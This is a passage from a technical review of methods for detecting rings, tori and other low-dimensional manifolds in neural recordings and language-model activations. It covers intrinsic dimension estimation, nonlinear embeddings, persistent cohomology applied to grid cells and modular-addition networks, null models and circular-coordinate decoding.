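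Nonlinear estimators use distances between neighbouring points. For each point, the TwoNN method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The typical ratio in d dimensions is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The method estimates d from these ratios, and the manifold's curvature doesn't affect the estimate if the points are dense enough for each neighbourhood to look flat.

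Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, tested such estimators on simulated data whose dimension was known. They sampled six signals from the firing rates of a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them into 96 channels. In some versions, they also passed each channel through a steep exponential function, which curves the manifold. Without noise or curvature, every method found six dimensions. With strong curvature, the linear methods' errors reached 400% or more, giving estimates above 30, while the neighbour-based methods stayed accurate. Adding noise with 1% of the signal's power then made the neighbour-based methods overestimate the dimension by about 200%. When the true dimension was high, these methods underestimated it, and their estimates for curved data levelled off at around 13. No method was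 reliable above 20 dimensions.

Noise distorts dimension estimates because it dominates at short range. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), TwoNN estimated a dimension of 18.7 for 500 points from a one-dimensional manifold in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of 0.05. On a ring of radius 1, 500 points lie about 0.013 apart, much less than the noise, so a point's nearest neighbours depend more on the noise than on the ring. Larger neighbourhoods would average out the noise but would no longer be flat, a trade-off that *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls the noise–curvature dilemma. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unreliable estimators have contributed to conflicting reports of high- and low-dimensional manifolds in the brain, and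 proposes an estimator meant to be more robust.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a transformer layer can't raise the intrinsic dimension of a set of inputs, because it can stretch the distance between any two inputs by at most some fixed factor. Yet many studies report that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, and interpret the rise and fall as stages of abstraction. When Schulte and Rügamer ran a standard estimator on 10,000 text passages, their estimates also rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

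The proof concerns dimension at arbitrarily small scales. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so at those scales their activations are isolated points, which have dimension 0. The estimates may still describe something real about the cloud of activations at the scale of typical distances between texts, but an analyst looking for a ring can't use them to count the variables a layer encodes.

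### Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP

PCA works poorly when tuning is narrow because straight-line distances between population states then reflect differences in heading only when the headings are close. With s = 0.2, states for headings 46° apart are 99% as far apart as states for opposite headings.

Isomap, a method from 2000, builds long distances out of short ones. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours and takes the distance D(i, j) between any two points to be the length of the shortest path through the links. It then looks for positions yᵢ in a few dimensions whose straight-line distances match these path lengths. To do so, it computes

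B = −½ H D² H

where D² holds the squared path lengths and H is the matrix that subtracts the average from each row and column. The leading eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the new coordinates. They make the products yᵢ · yⱼ match the entries of B as closely as the chosen number of dimensions allows.

On a densely sampled ring without noise, the path length is proportional to the angle between two headings, whatever the tuning width. The first two Isomap coordinates then trace a circle and account for 81% of the variance that flat coordinates can represent, whereas the first two principal components account for 24% when s = 0.2. Isomap thus suits an unknown curved manifold with one or two variables, but it discards the manifold's bends, which may themselves be of interest. A few noisy points between two distant parts of the ring can also create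 a shortcut that distorts many path lengths.

t-SNE and UMAP give up on long distances. t-SNE turns the distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a page so that the probabilities there are as similar as possible. UMAP builds a weighted network of neighbours and looks for a layout that preserves it. Both are good at showing clusters, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* prefers UMAP to t-SNE because it keeps more of the large-scale arrangement. But the axes of these plots have no meaning, the gaps between groups are unreliable, and the result depends on settings such as the number of neighbours. They are methods for drawing pictures, and the pictures can contain loops and breaks that the data lack.

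### Why a ring has no single flat coordinate

None of these methods can reduce a ring to one number without distorting it. Suppose a method assigns each heading θ a coordinate g(θ) that changes smoothly, and let h(θ) = g(θ) − g(θ + 180°). Then h(θ + 180°) = −h(θ), so h must be zero at some heading. At that heading, the animal has the same coordinate as when it faces the opposite way.

The alternative is to cut the ring and lay it out as a line, just as compass bearings jump from 360 to 0. Neighbouring states on either side of the cut then land at opposite ends of the line. A ring fits in a plane, but a torus doesn't, so any two-dimensional plot of a grid-cell module must tear or fold the torus.

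Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, avoid the cut by using a coordinate that is circular from the start. Their method, mGPLVM, is a latent-variable model, which means that it explains the recorded activity by a hidden variable and estimates both together:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ(gⱼ) + noise

Here yᵢⱼ is the activity of unit i at moment j, gⱼ is the hidden state, and fᵢ is the unit's tuning curve. The analyst chooses the manifold on which g lies, such as a line, a ring, a torus or the set of rotations in three dimensions. The tuning curves can have any shape that is smooth along the manifold. On a ring, 359° and 1° are close together, so a unit must respond similarly to both.

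To compare manifolds, Jensen and colleagues fit each one's tuning curves on half of the moments. For the remaining moments, they infer the hidden state from half of the units and use it to predict the activity of the others. They then choose the manifold that gives the best predictions. In simulations with three different manifolds, the true one was the most likely in all 30 data sets. In recordings from 16 segments of the fruit fly's head-direction circuit, a ring predicted held-out activity better than a line. The line's tuning curves became very uncertain near its two ends, because each end lacked the data from the other side of the point where the ring was cut.

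The method discards as noise whatever the hidden variable doesn't explain. This is reasonable for a selected group of neurons, but not for a raw residual stream, where the unexplained part includes nearly everything in the text. The analyst would first need to remove most other variables from the activations.

### Methods that use labels or time

When the analyst knows the variable, labels can guide the reduction. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a guess about the shape. For a circle, with the labels y scaled so that a full cycle runs from 0 to 1, the ideal distance between two points is the straight line across the circle:

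d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

This is 2 for dates half a year apart and almost 0 for 31 December and 1 January. The method then finds the linear projection W that brings the distances between activations as close as possible to the ideal ones, by minimising

Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

over all pairs. Other formulas for d give a line, a semicircle, a logarithmic scale or a set of equally distant clusters. To compare the shapes, Tiblias and colleagues apply W to examples that it has not been fitted to and compute the stress:

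S = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ) )² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

Testing on new examples is essential because a projection from 3,072 dimensions to three has 9,216 adjustable weights and can fit even random labels on its training examples.

The prompts described three people and a date, duration or other time for each, then asked the model to pick one of the people. A circle fitted calendar dates best in all five instruction-tuned models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A logarithmic line fitted durations, but this may be because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically. The best-fitting shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, the activations at its last token fitted separate clusters better than a circle.

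In Llama-3.2-3B, adding noise within a two-dimensional subspace found by the method reduced accuracy on the date questions. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until the subspaces had about 100 dimensions. The two-dimensional subspace therefore matters to the model's answers. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on the circular arrangement within it, because noise destroys any arrangement.

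The scores for different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the best-scoring shapes. This may be partly because a linear projection is very flexible when a variable has few values. If the centroids for 12 months point in 12 unrelated directions, some projection will place them on a circle, another will place them on a line, and new examples of the same months will fit both. Testing on months left out of the fitting would be a stricter check. The method is best at measuring a known variable when there is already a plausible guess about its shape. It discards everything unrelated to the labels and can only test shapes that researchers have proposed.

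CEBRA, a method from Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, needs no guess about the shape. It trains a neural network to map each population state to a point in a small space. Each training step uses a reference state x, one "positive" state y₊ that should land near it, and several "negative" states yᵢ that should land further away. The network minimises

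−ψ(x, y₊) + log Σ exp ψ(x, yᵢ)

where ψ measures how similar the positions of two states are in the small space. The choice of positives decides what the space preserves. They can be states with similar labels, such as nearby positions of the animal, or simply states recorded at nearly the same time, which requires no labels at all. A hybrid version uses both.

Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on 48 to 120 hippocampal cells per rat, recorded while the rats ran back and forth on a straight 1.6 m track. Both the labelled and the time-only versions produced a ring, because these cells respond differently in the two running directions, so the outward and return runs form separate paths that meet at the ends. A decoder using the labelled embedding located the rat with a median error of about 5 cm. Because a network this flexible might have produced a ring from the labels alone, the researchers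 also trained it on shuffled labels. The ring disappeared and the error rose to about 45 cm.

CEBRA bends the space and discards the original distances, so readers can infer little about the activations from the size or curvature of a loop in its output. The time-only version also assumes that the variable changes slowly. This is true of a running rat's position, and perhaps of a document's topic, but not of a quantity that jumps from one token to the next.

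### Principal components first, nonlinear methods second

A common compromise is to keep the first few principal components and apply a nonlinear method to those. This saves computation, which is why *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* cut LLaMA activations from 4,096 to 512 dimensions before making any plots. Keeping fewer components also removes noise. In the earlier invented example of a ring hidden by scatter along 1,000 axes, two activations with the same value were almost as far apart as two with opposite values. Within the plane of the ring, those distances are about 0.6 and 2.1, so any method that relies on neighbours can work.

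Reducing the number of dimensions needn't damage the shape. With s = 0.2, keeping only the first sine and cosine pair discards 76% of the variance but leaves a perfect circle with every heading in the right order. Gardner and colleagues likewise kept only six components of their grid-cell data before looking for the torus.

The compromise fails when other variables take up the leading components. If they displace the first pair but leave the second, the projection is a circle that goes around twice per turn, so opposite headings fall on the same point. Strong curvature also makes noise harder to remove with PCA. Altan and colleagues found that PCA cleaned up their flat data well enough to give correct dimension estimates even with a lot of noise, but a neural network trained to remove noise did better on curved data. For transformers, it is safer to isolate the variable before reducing the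 dimensions, using centroids or a labelled subspace, and to check that the result is stable as the number of components changes.

| Question | Suitable methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an unknown variable? | PCA followed by Isomap; time-only CEBRA if the variable changes slowly | Stronger variables can hide the one of interest |
| Where does each activation lie on a known variable? | Supervised multi-dimensional scaling; CEBRA with labels | Both need labels, and flexible fits need tests on new data |
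| What does the cloud look like? | PCA for overall layout; UMAP or t-SNE for clusters | UMAP and t-SNE distort long distances |
| Is the manifold a line, a ring or a torus? | A few principal components, then persistent cohomology; mGPLVM to compare named candidates | Both need data in which one manifold dominates |

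## Detecting rings and tori with persistent cohomology

After reducing the data to a few dimensions, an analyst still has to identify their shape. A two-dimensional plot can be enough for a clean ring, but a torus doesn't fit in two dimensions. Persistent cohomology instead counts the holes in the point cloud. Bending or stretching a manifold doesn't change its number of holes, so a ring gets the same count whether it lies nearly flat or bends through twelve dimensions.

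### Counting holes at every scale

A set of separate points has gaps but no holes, so the method puts a small ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As they grow, the balls merge into pieces that surround holes, and eventually they fill the holes in. At each size, the method counts the components (separate pieces), the loops (holes like the one through a ring) and the voids (sealed cavities like the inside of a football). These counts are called Betti numbers.

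| Shape | Components | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, disc or solid blob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the torus's loops goes the long way around the doughnut, and the other goes around the tube. The void is the hollow inside the tube. Neither a line nor a blob has holes, so the method can't tell them apart and can't recognise a variable with two ends, such as the year.

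Each feature appears at one ball size and disappears at a larger one. A barcode shows each feature as a bar running between those two sizes. Accidental gaps between neighbouring points close quickly and leave short bars, while a hole in the manifold stays open over a wide range of sizes and leaves a long one. Analysts therefore count only the long bars. Many papers use persistent homology, a closely related calculation that gives the same barcode.

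Eight points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 show how this works. In practice, software uses the distances between points instead of balls. It links two points once the distance between them is within a threshold, and fills in a triangle once it has linked each pair of corners.

| Threshold | Links | Filled triangles | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
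| 0.77 to 1.41 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 to 1.85 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.85 to 2 | 24 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The number of independent closed paths is links − points + components. Subtracting the paths that triangles fill in gives the number of loops. At a threshold of 1, there is 8 − 8 + 1 = 1 closed path and no triangle to fill it. At 1.5, there are nine paths and the triangles fill eight, leaving one loop. At 1.9, some triangles cover the circle's centre, and the triangles fill all 17 paths, so no loop remains. The barcode therefore has one loop bar, from 0.77 to 1.85.

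With 100 points, the bar would run from 0.06 to 1.75. If one of the eight points is missing, the loop appears only at 1.41, and if two neighbouring points are missing, it never appears. The data therefore have to cover the whole ring, which is a problem for any variable with values that rarely appear in text.

A long bar also doesn't show that the ring is continuous, since eight isolated points produce one. *Spokes, not a Ring* found that a language model's weekday activations form seven clusters with empty arcs between them. A barcode would still show a loop, because seven points give a bar from 0.87 to 1.95.

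### The grid-cell analysis, step by step

Gardner and colleagues analyzed one grid-cell module at a time. They smoothed each cell's spikes over time with a Gaussian (standard deviation 50 milliseconds, or 25 in slow-wave sleep) and sampled the resulting firing rates every 50 milliseconds. For waking recordings, they dropped moments when the rat moved slower than 2.5 cm per second. They then kept the 15,000 population states with the highest average firing, which removed the moments in slow-wave sleep when the whole population repeatedly falls almost silent.

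Next they rescaled each cell's activity to a common mean and spread and kept the first six principal components. The number six follows from the earlier argument about sines and cosines. The slowest waves on a ring are one sine and one cosine. A triangular lattice has three equally slow waves, in directions 60° apart, and each contributes a sine and a cosine, for six in total. In the recordings, the components after the sixth had no grid pattern, and the rat's position explained much less of their activity.

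The next step was to thin the 15,000 states to 1,200, because the calculation becomes very expensive for large point clouds. Finding voids can involve every set of four points, and 15,000 points have about two million billion such sets, compared with 86 billion for 1,200 points. To choose which states to keep, Gardner and colleagues gave each pair of neighbouring states a strength:

s′ᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/σᵢ)

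Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between states i and j, measured by the angle between their vectors. The scale σᵢ is chosen separately for each state, so that its strengths to its 1,500 nearest neighbours always add up to the same total. The two states in a pair can assign each other different strengths, so the researchers combined these into one:

sᵢⱼ = s′ᵢⱼ + s′ⱼᵢ − s′ᵢⱼs′ⱼᵢ

They then repeatedly picked the state with the greatest total strength to the states not yet picked. This favours states in dense neighbourhoods and leaves out outliers.

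For the 1,200 remaining states, they recalculated the strengths using 800 neighbours and took −log sᵢⱼ as the distance between two states. They then used Ripser, a standard program, to compute barcodes from these distances. Because every state has its own scale, the distances adjust for how densely the states are packed. A rat spends more time in some places than in others, so without this adjustment a rarely visited patch of the torus would be more likely to look like a hole.

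The last step was to find out how long the bars would be by chance. Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, wrapping the end of the recording around to the start. Every cell kept its own rate and rhythm but lost its timing relative to the others. They repeated the whole analysis on 1,000 such shuffles and used the longest bar from any of them as the threshold, with separate thresholds for components, loops and voids.

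All six modules, from three rats, passed while the rats foraged in an open box, each with one component, two loops and one void that outlasted everything in the shuffles. All six also passed on a wagon-wheel track, although it distorted the grids of individual cells. Five modules passed in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. The module that failed in both kinds of sleep had only 72 cells. The other module that failed in slow-wave sleep was the one where the torus reappeared in the bursting cells.

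The shuffles show that independently firing cells would not produce such bars, but they don't rule out that other forms of coordination might. Gardner and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

### Why the counts do not prove a torus

Other shapes have the same counts as a torus. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a sphere with two circles attached at a point, like a head with two ears. It has one component, two loops (the circles) and one void (the inside of the sphere). A population with this shape would not carry two independent circular variables, because its state could move around only one circle at a time.

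The difference is that a torus's two loops together sweep out its surface, while the ears have nothing to do with the surface of the head. An operation called the cup product detects this. Take one tile of the grid-cell map, a rhombus with its opposite edges glued together. Let α be how many tile-widths a link moves to the right and β how many it moves up. For a triangle with corners p, q and r, the product is

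(α ∪ β)(pqr) = α(pq) × β(qr)

A diagonal cuts the tile into two triangles. In one, the links go right and then up, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. In the other, they go up and then right, so the product is 0 × 0 = 0, and the total over the torus is 1. On the head with ears, α and β are zero everywhere on the head, and the ears are circles with no triangles, so the total is 0.

Ivshina and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a range of scales over which two loops have a non-zero product. They applied it to the same 27 recordings, each of one module in one condition. Gardner and colleagues had found the torus's counts in 24 of these. The stricter test confirmed a torus in 17, including 12 of the 15 waking recordings but only 5 of the 12 from sleep.

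Two of the ten failures had convincing barcodes, with two long loops and a long void, but the void appeared only after the longest loop had closed. In a torus, all three features must exist together at some scale. The other eight had noisy barcodes, which Ivshina and colleagues suggest might come from too few cells, a mixture of cell types or their thinning of the data from 1,200 states to 500. Thinning is a plausible cause because, on a simulated torus with heavy noise, the test succeeded in 80% of runs with 250 points and in none with 150. The failures are therefore weak evidence against a torus, though they leave the sleep result less secure than the waking one.

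Bar length can mislead in both directions. When Ivshina and colleagues attached a sphere to a torus, the longest bar for a void belonged to the sphere. When they cut a patch out of a torus, the void's bar became very short, but the cup product still revealed the torus.

Their test also has a gap. The theorem behind it assumes a closed surface with two distinct sides, and a Klein bottle is a closed surface with only one. The program counts holes using arithmetic modulo 2, in which a Klein bottle has the same counts as a torus and also has two loops with a non-zero product. Gardner and colleagues worked modulo 47, where a Klein bottle has one loop and no void, so the two analyses rule out different shapes that could be mistaken for a torus. After detecting the torus, Gardner and colleagues also assigned each state a pair of angles and checked that individual cells fired at one place on the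 resulting torus.

### Tori and discs in networks that add

The clearest use of these counts on transformers is in networks far smaller than a language model. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Each number is a position on a cycle, so the input has two circular variables and the answer has one.

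They compared four designs, which differ in how the two numbers' vectors reach the first feed-forward layer.

| Design | How the vectors are combined | Usual shape in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | Added together | Disc |
| Uniform-attention transformer | Attention with fixed, equal weights | Disc |
| Ordinary transformer | Attention with learned weights | Disc |
| MLP-Concat | Placed side by side | Torus |

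An earlier paper argued that the two transformers learn different algorithms, called the pizza and the clock. In the clock, attention would already have combined the two numbers into a single angle for their sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that both transformers form the disc associated with the pizza.

They first had to decide which units to analyse together. In these networks, each unit responds to a and b as waves of a particular frequency f, so they used a Fourier transform to sort the units by frequency. This does the job that sorting cells into modules does for grid cells. Before its nonlinearity, a unit in one of these groups computes approximately

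cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ), where θa = 2πfa/59 and θb = 2πfb/59

The angles φ and ψ are fixed for each unit. Expanding the cosines gives

cos φ cos θa − sin φ sin θa + cos ψ cos θb − sin ψ sin θb

If φ and ψ vary independently from unit to unit, the group's activity depends on four numbers: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The first two trace a ring for a and the last two a ring for b, which together make a torus. If φ = ψ in every unit, the expression becomes

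cos φ (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ (sin θa + sin θb)

Only the two sums in brackets now matter. They are the components of the arrow formed by adding two arrows of length 1, one in direction θa and the other in direction θb. The tip of the combined arrow can land anywhere in a disc of radius 2.

The disc is a linear projection of the torus, obtained by adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth. This projection removes both loops and the void, so the counts go from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 0), but it loses little information about the numbers. Unless the two arrows point in opposite directions, their sum determines the two angles, though not which belongs to a and which to b, and addition doesn't depend on that order.

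To test the theory, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured φ and ψ in 703 trained networks of each design. The two angles matched in MLP-Add, matched closely in both transformers and were spread widely in MLP-Concat. They also computed barcodes for 100 networks of each design at each of three depths, with one point for each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. The first layers mostly had the predicted shapes. In later layers, MLP-Concat went directly from a torus to a circle, which is the shape of the answer. The other designs also reached the circle, sometimes after forming another disc.

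The barcodes also sometimes missed small holes. They indicated a disc for some of the networks' final outputs, but every such case that the researchers checked by hand had a small hole.

Neither transformer formed a torus, even though both received two circular variables. A failed torus test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the two variables, since an earlier layer may have added them together. The test is worth applying to the individual components that write to the residual stream as well as to their sum.

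In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for a single ring in two-layer transformers they trained on modular addition, a task where a network often memorises its examples long before it can solve new ones. For addition modulo 197, the point cloud was the 197 vectors that represent the numbers before the first layer. The longest loop bar was about 0.08 long while the network was only memorising, and grew to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network learned to solve new examples.

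Tang and colleagues also trained networks with some of the answers scrambled. When 20% or more were scrambled, the networks never learned to generalise, and the link between the loop and accuracy largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the loop comes with learning addition and not just with long training. However, the loop usually grew about 1,000 training steps after accuracy improved, so it may be a later tidying of the representation rather than what first made correct answers possible. The analysis counted only components and loops, so it couldn't have detected a torus.

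### Tori seen in plots

Other papers infer a ring or torus from a plot. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), Chen, Hasan and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply modulo 165 and plotted its number vectors along their first three principal components. They thought the curved patterns suggested "circular or toroidal geometry", but they describe the plot as qualitative and base their main claims on a Fourier analysis. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces a text-embedding model's vectors from 3,072 dimensions to three and finds that colours and dates lie roughly around loops.

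Plots like these are a reasonable way to find candidates but particularly poor evidence for a torus. The torus in MLP-Concat spreads its variance almost equally over four components. A plot of three of them would show the points (cos θa, sin θa, cos θb), which form a cylinder, so a real torus may not look like a torus. A single ring with noise around it does look like a doughnut in three dimensions, but the doughnut is solid, with one loop and no void.

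Another difficulty is that the torus may be built into the system, as it is in *TIGeR* (2026), which matches photographs to times and places. Its developers designed it to encode time as a point on a torus. When they plotted 2,000 pairs of images and times, they saw a "torus-like manifold" for time of year and time of day. The plot is evidence that the images line up with the built-in torus, but not that a network would learn a torus without being designed to use one.

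### Replacing the time shuffle

Most of the grid-cell analysis also works on transformer activations once the analyst has isolated a variable. One exception is the step that selects the most active states, because a large residual-stream norm, such as the one at the first token position, doesn't indicate a clear signal.

Choosing the null model takes the most thought. Time-shifted nulls don't work for separate prompts, which have no shared timeline. Permuting each residual-stream coordinate across prompts is a similar method, but the result would depend on the stream's axes, which are largely arbitrary. Better replacements exist, and each can be used to test a different hypothesis.

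| Null model | What it preserves | What a clearly longer bar would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the scores on each principal component across prompts | The spread of scores on each component | The components combine to form a hole |
| Shuffle the labels, then recompute the centroids or subspace | The activations and the flexibility of the method | The hole depends on the variable's values |
| Use random sets of words or prompts of the same size | The model and the number of points | The hole is particular to this variable |
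| Use an untrained network, or one trained on scrambled answers | The architecture and the inputs | The hole comes from learning the task |

Permuting principal-component scores is the closest match to the time shuffle. On a ring, each point is (cos θ, sin θ). The permutation pairs each cosine with the sine of some other angle, so the points spread over a square and fill in the centre. In a related test, Chen and colleagues showed that groups of related numbers need fewer principal components than random sets of tokens of the same size.

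Each null data set has to go through every step of the original analysis, especially when the analyst used labels to fit a flexible projection. Shuffling the labels shrinks the point cloud, because averages over random groups all lie near the overall mean. All the bars then become short, whatever the cloud's shape. Dividing the scale at which a loop closes by the scale at which it appears removes this effect of size. For the eight points on a circle, the ratio is 2.4 at any size.

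Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, use this ratio to avoid shuffling. They conjecture that the bars produced by random data follow one distribution, almost regardless of where the data come from. If they are right, each bar would have its own p-value. This would be a convenient first check, but it could only show that a hole is unlikely to be noise, not that the chosen variable produces it. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) provides a randomisation test of whether two sets of barcodes, such as those from trained and untrained networks, come from the same process.

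The choice of null model can decide the result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) looked for loops in how models trained on biological data represent genes. The loops were significant against one null model in 11 of 12 layers, but against another, based on rewiring the connections between genes, none of 24 tests was significant. A language-model study that used only one null model might likewise find loops that are not significant against another.

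### How few language-model studies run the test

Several 2026 papers compute barcodes for language models but mostly use them as numerical summaries. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) computes barcodes from the final-token activations of 250 prompts at each of five layers and reduces each barcode to 41 statistics. *TIPS* (2026) measures the components and loops formed by the tokens of a single question, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) applies persistent homology to attention patterns. None of these papers tests whether a chosen variable forms a ring or a torus.

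*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) counts both loops and voids in whole clouds of transformer representations through training. It finds a few short-lived loops and almost no voids at any layer. One would expect this result from such mixed clouds even if the model contained many rings.

No 2026 study seems to have isolated a variable in a large language model, computed its barcode up to voids and compared it with a suitable null model. The evidence for rings of months or weekdays comes mainly from plots, fitted circles and interventions. Software is not the obstacle, since *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a program that takes neural recordings from point cloud to barcode, shuffle test and circular coordinates, and that also accepts a general matrix of population activity.

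A first test for a torus could use prompts that combine the 12 months with the 24 hours of the day. If a model represented the two cycles as rings of radius 1 in separate planes, both loops and the void would be present in the 288 centroids at every threshold from 0.58 to 1.73. That range is wide enough to stand out if the noise is modest. The same prompts would produce a disc if the model added the two rings together in one plane.

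## Turning a detected shape into a measured coordinate

A barcode shows that a loop exists, but not where each point lies on it. To follow a variable over time, an analyst needs a number for every point. The circular coordinates method computes this number from the same calculation that finds the loop. SPUD (spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding) fits a curve to the points and measures distance along it. Neuroscientists have used both methods to recover a mouse's head direction from its neural activity alone.

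### From links to angles

*Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) shows how to use a detected loop to give every point an angle. When persistent cohomology finds a loop, it also assigns a whole number α to each link between neighbouring points. To see how, we can picture a cut across the ring. A link that crosses the cut forwards gets 1, one that crosses it backwards gets −1, and all others get 0. These numbers add up to 0 around any filled triangle and to 1 on a full trip around the loop.

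The method then finds a position f for each point, measured in turns, that minimises

Σ (f(b) − f(a) + α(ab))²

over all links from a point a to a point b. The expression in brackets is the step that the coordinate takes along that link, so the fit spreads one full turn as evenly as it can over the links. Dropping any whole turns from f leaves the point's angle.

In the four-cell ring, for example, the states at headings of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are 40 apart if they are neighbours and 56.6 apart if they are opposite. Any threshold between those two distances gives four links and no triangles.

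| Link | α | Step if f = 0 everywhere | Step after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 90° to 180° | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 180° to 270° | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 270° to 0° | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| Sum of squares | | 1 | ¼ |

The steps always add up to 1, because each f appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum of squares is smallest when the steps are equal, which makes f equal to the correct headings of 0, ¼, ½ and ¾.

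The measured coordinate depends on which loop the analyst picks. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson scattered 400 noisy points around a circle, and the longest-lasting loop gave almost exactly the true angle. A short-lived loop, taken at a smaller scale, gave a coordinate that wound around a small gap in the data.

The method also works on very long vectors if one variable dominates. Another test used 657 images of a rotating cube, each a list of 120,000 numbers. The researchers computed angles for 50 representative images, called landmarks, and interpolated the rest. The resulting coordinate followed the cube's rotation. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (2018) extends the use of landmarks so that an analyst can compute angles for new points without repeating the whole analysis.

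### Correcting for common and rare values

The fit counts every link equally, so it distorts the angles when some values are more common than others. Suppose the data contain ten states at each of the headings 0° and 90°, but only one at each of 180° and 270°. Then there are 100 links between 0° and 90°, but only one between 180° and 270°. The sum of squares is smallest when the 100 links have tiny steps and the single link has a huge one, so the fitted angles are 0°, 3°, 33° and 330°.

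*Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (Paik and Park, 2023) describes this effect and tests two corrections. One weights the links by how densely the points are packed. The other replaces the squares with a higher power, so the largest step dominates the sum. In the example, minimising the largest step gives four quarter turns again.

Rybakken, Baas and Dunn weight the links differently in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction* (2018). For every link, they find the shortest closed path that goes around the loop and includes that link. Each link's weight is the number of these paths that use it, divided by the square of the link's length. In the example, every path has to use the single link between 180° and 270°, while the paths are spread over the 100 links between 0° and 90°. The total weight is therefore the same for all four gaps, and the fit gives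 quarter turns.

In natural text, some months, years and numbers appear far more often than others. Researchers who write their own prompts can avoid this imbalance by using every value equally often.

### Fitting a curve to the points

SPUD (2019) uses persistent homology to find the shape of the point cloud and other methods to estimate its intrinsic dimension. It then fits a curve or surface of the same shape. For a ring, this is a closed chain of straight segments joining about 12 anchor points. SPUD first places the anchor points at the centres of clusters in the data, then moves them to bring the curve closer to the data, with a penalty for long, winding curves. The coordinate is the distance along the curve from an arbitrary starting point, rescaled so that the whole length is 360°. To decode a new state, SPUD finds the nearest point on the curve and reads off its angle.

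Length along the curve doesn't depend on how many states lie on each stretch, so uneven data distort the coordinate less as long as the curve follows the ring. SPUD can also fit a curve with two ends, such as one for years, where circular coordinates don't work because there is no loop.

SPUD assumes that equal lengths of curve correspond to equal changes in the variable. This is true by symmetry if the cells have identical, evenly spaced tuning curves, but it may not hold in a language model. For example, Tiblias and colleagues found that durations fitted a logarithmic line best, so length along that line would measure the logarithm of the duration.

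### Recovering a mouse's head direction

SPUD's developers tested it on recordings from seven mice foraging in an open enclosure, using cells in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a brain region with many head-direction cells. They divided the recordings into bins of about 100 milliseconds and included every recorded thalamic cell, regardless of tuning. They found a ring in all seven mice, although the animals' position, speed and turning also varied. The ring bent through so many dimensions that PCA often failed to show it, so they used Isomap before fitting the curve.

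The more detailed decoding results come from the best recordings, those of three mice whose typical error was below 0.5 radians (29°). In one 31-minute session, the blind angle closely followed the head direction measured by a camera. The developers aligned the two angles' starting points and directions of rotation only after decoding.

The blind angle also explained the cells' activity better than the measured head direction did. In that session, it accounted for about 94% of the covariance between cells (their tendency to fire more or less together), compared with about 75% for the measured direction. It explained the firing of individual cells significantly better in two of the three mice. In the third mouse, which had only ten recorded cells, it also did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

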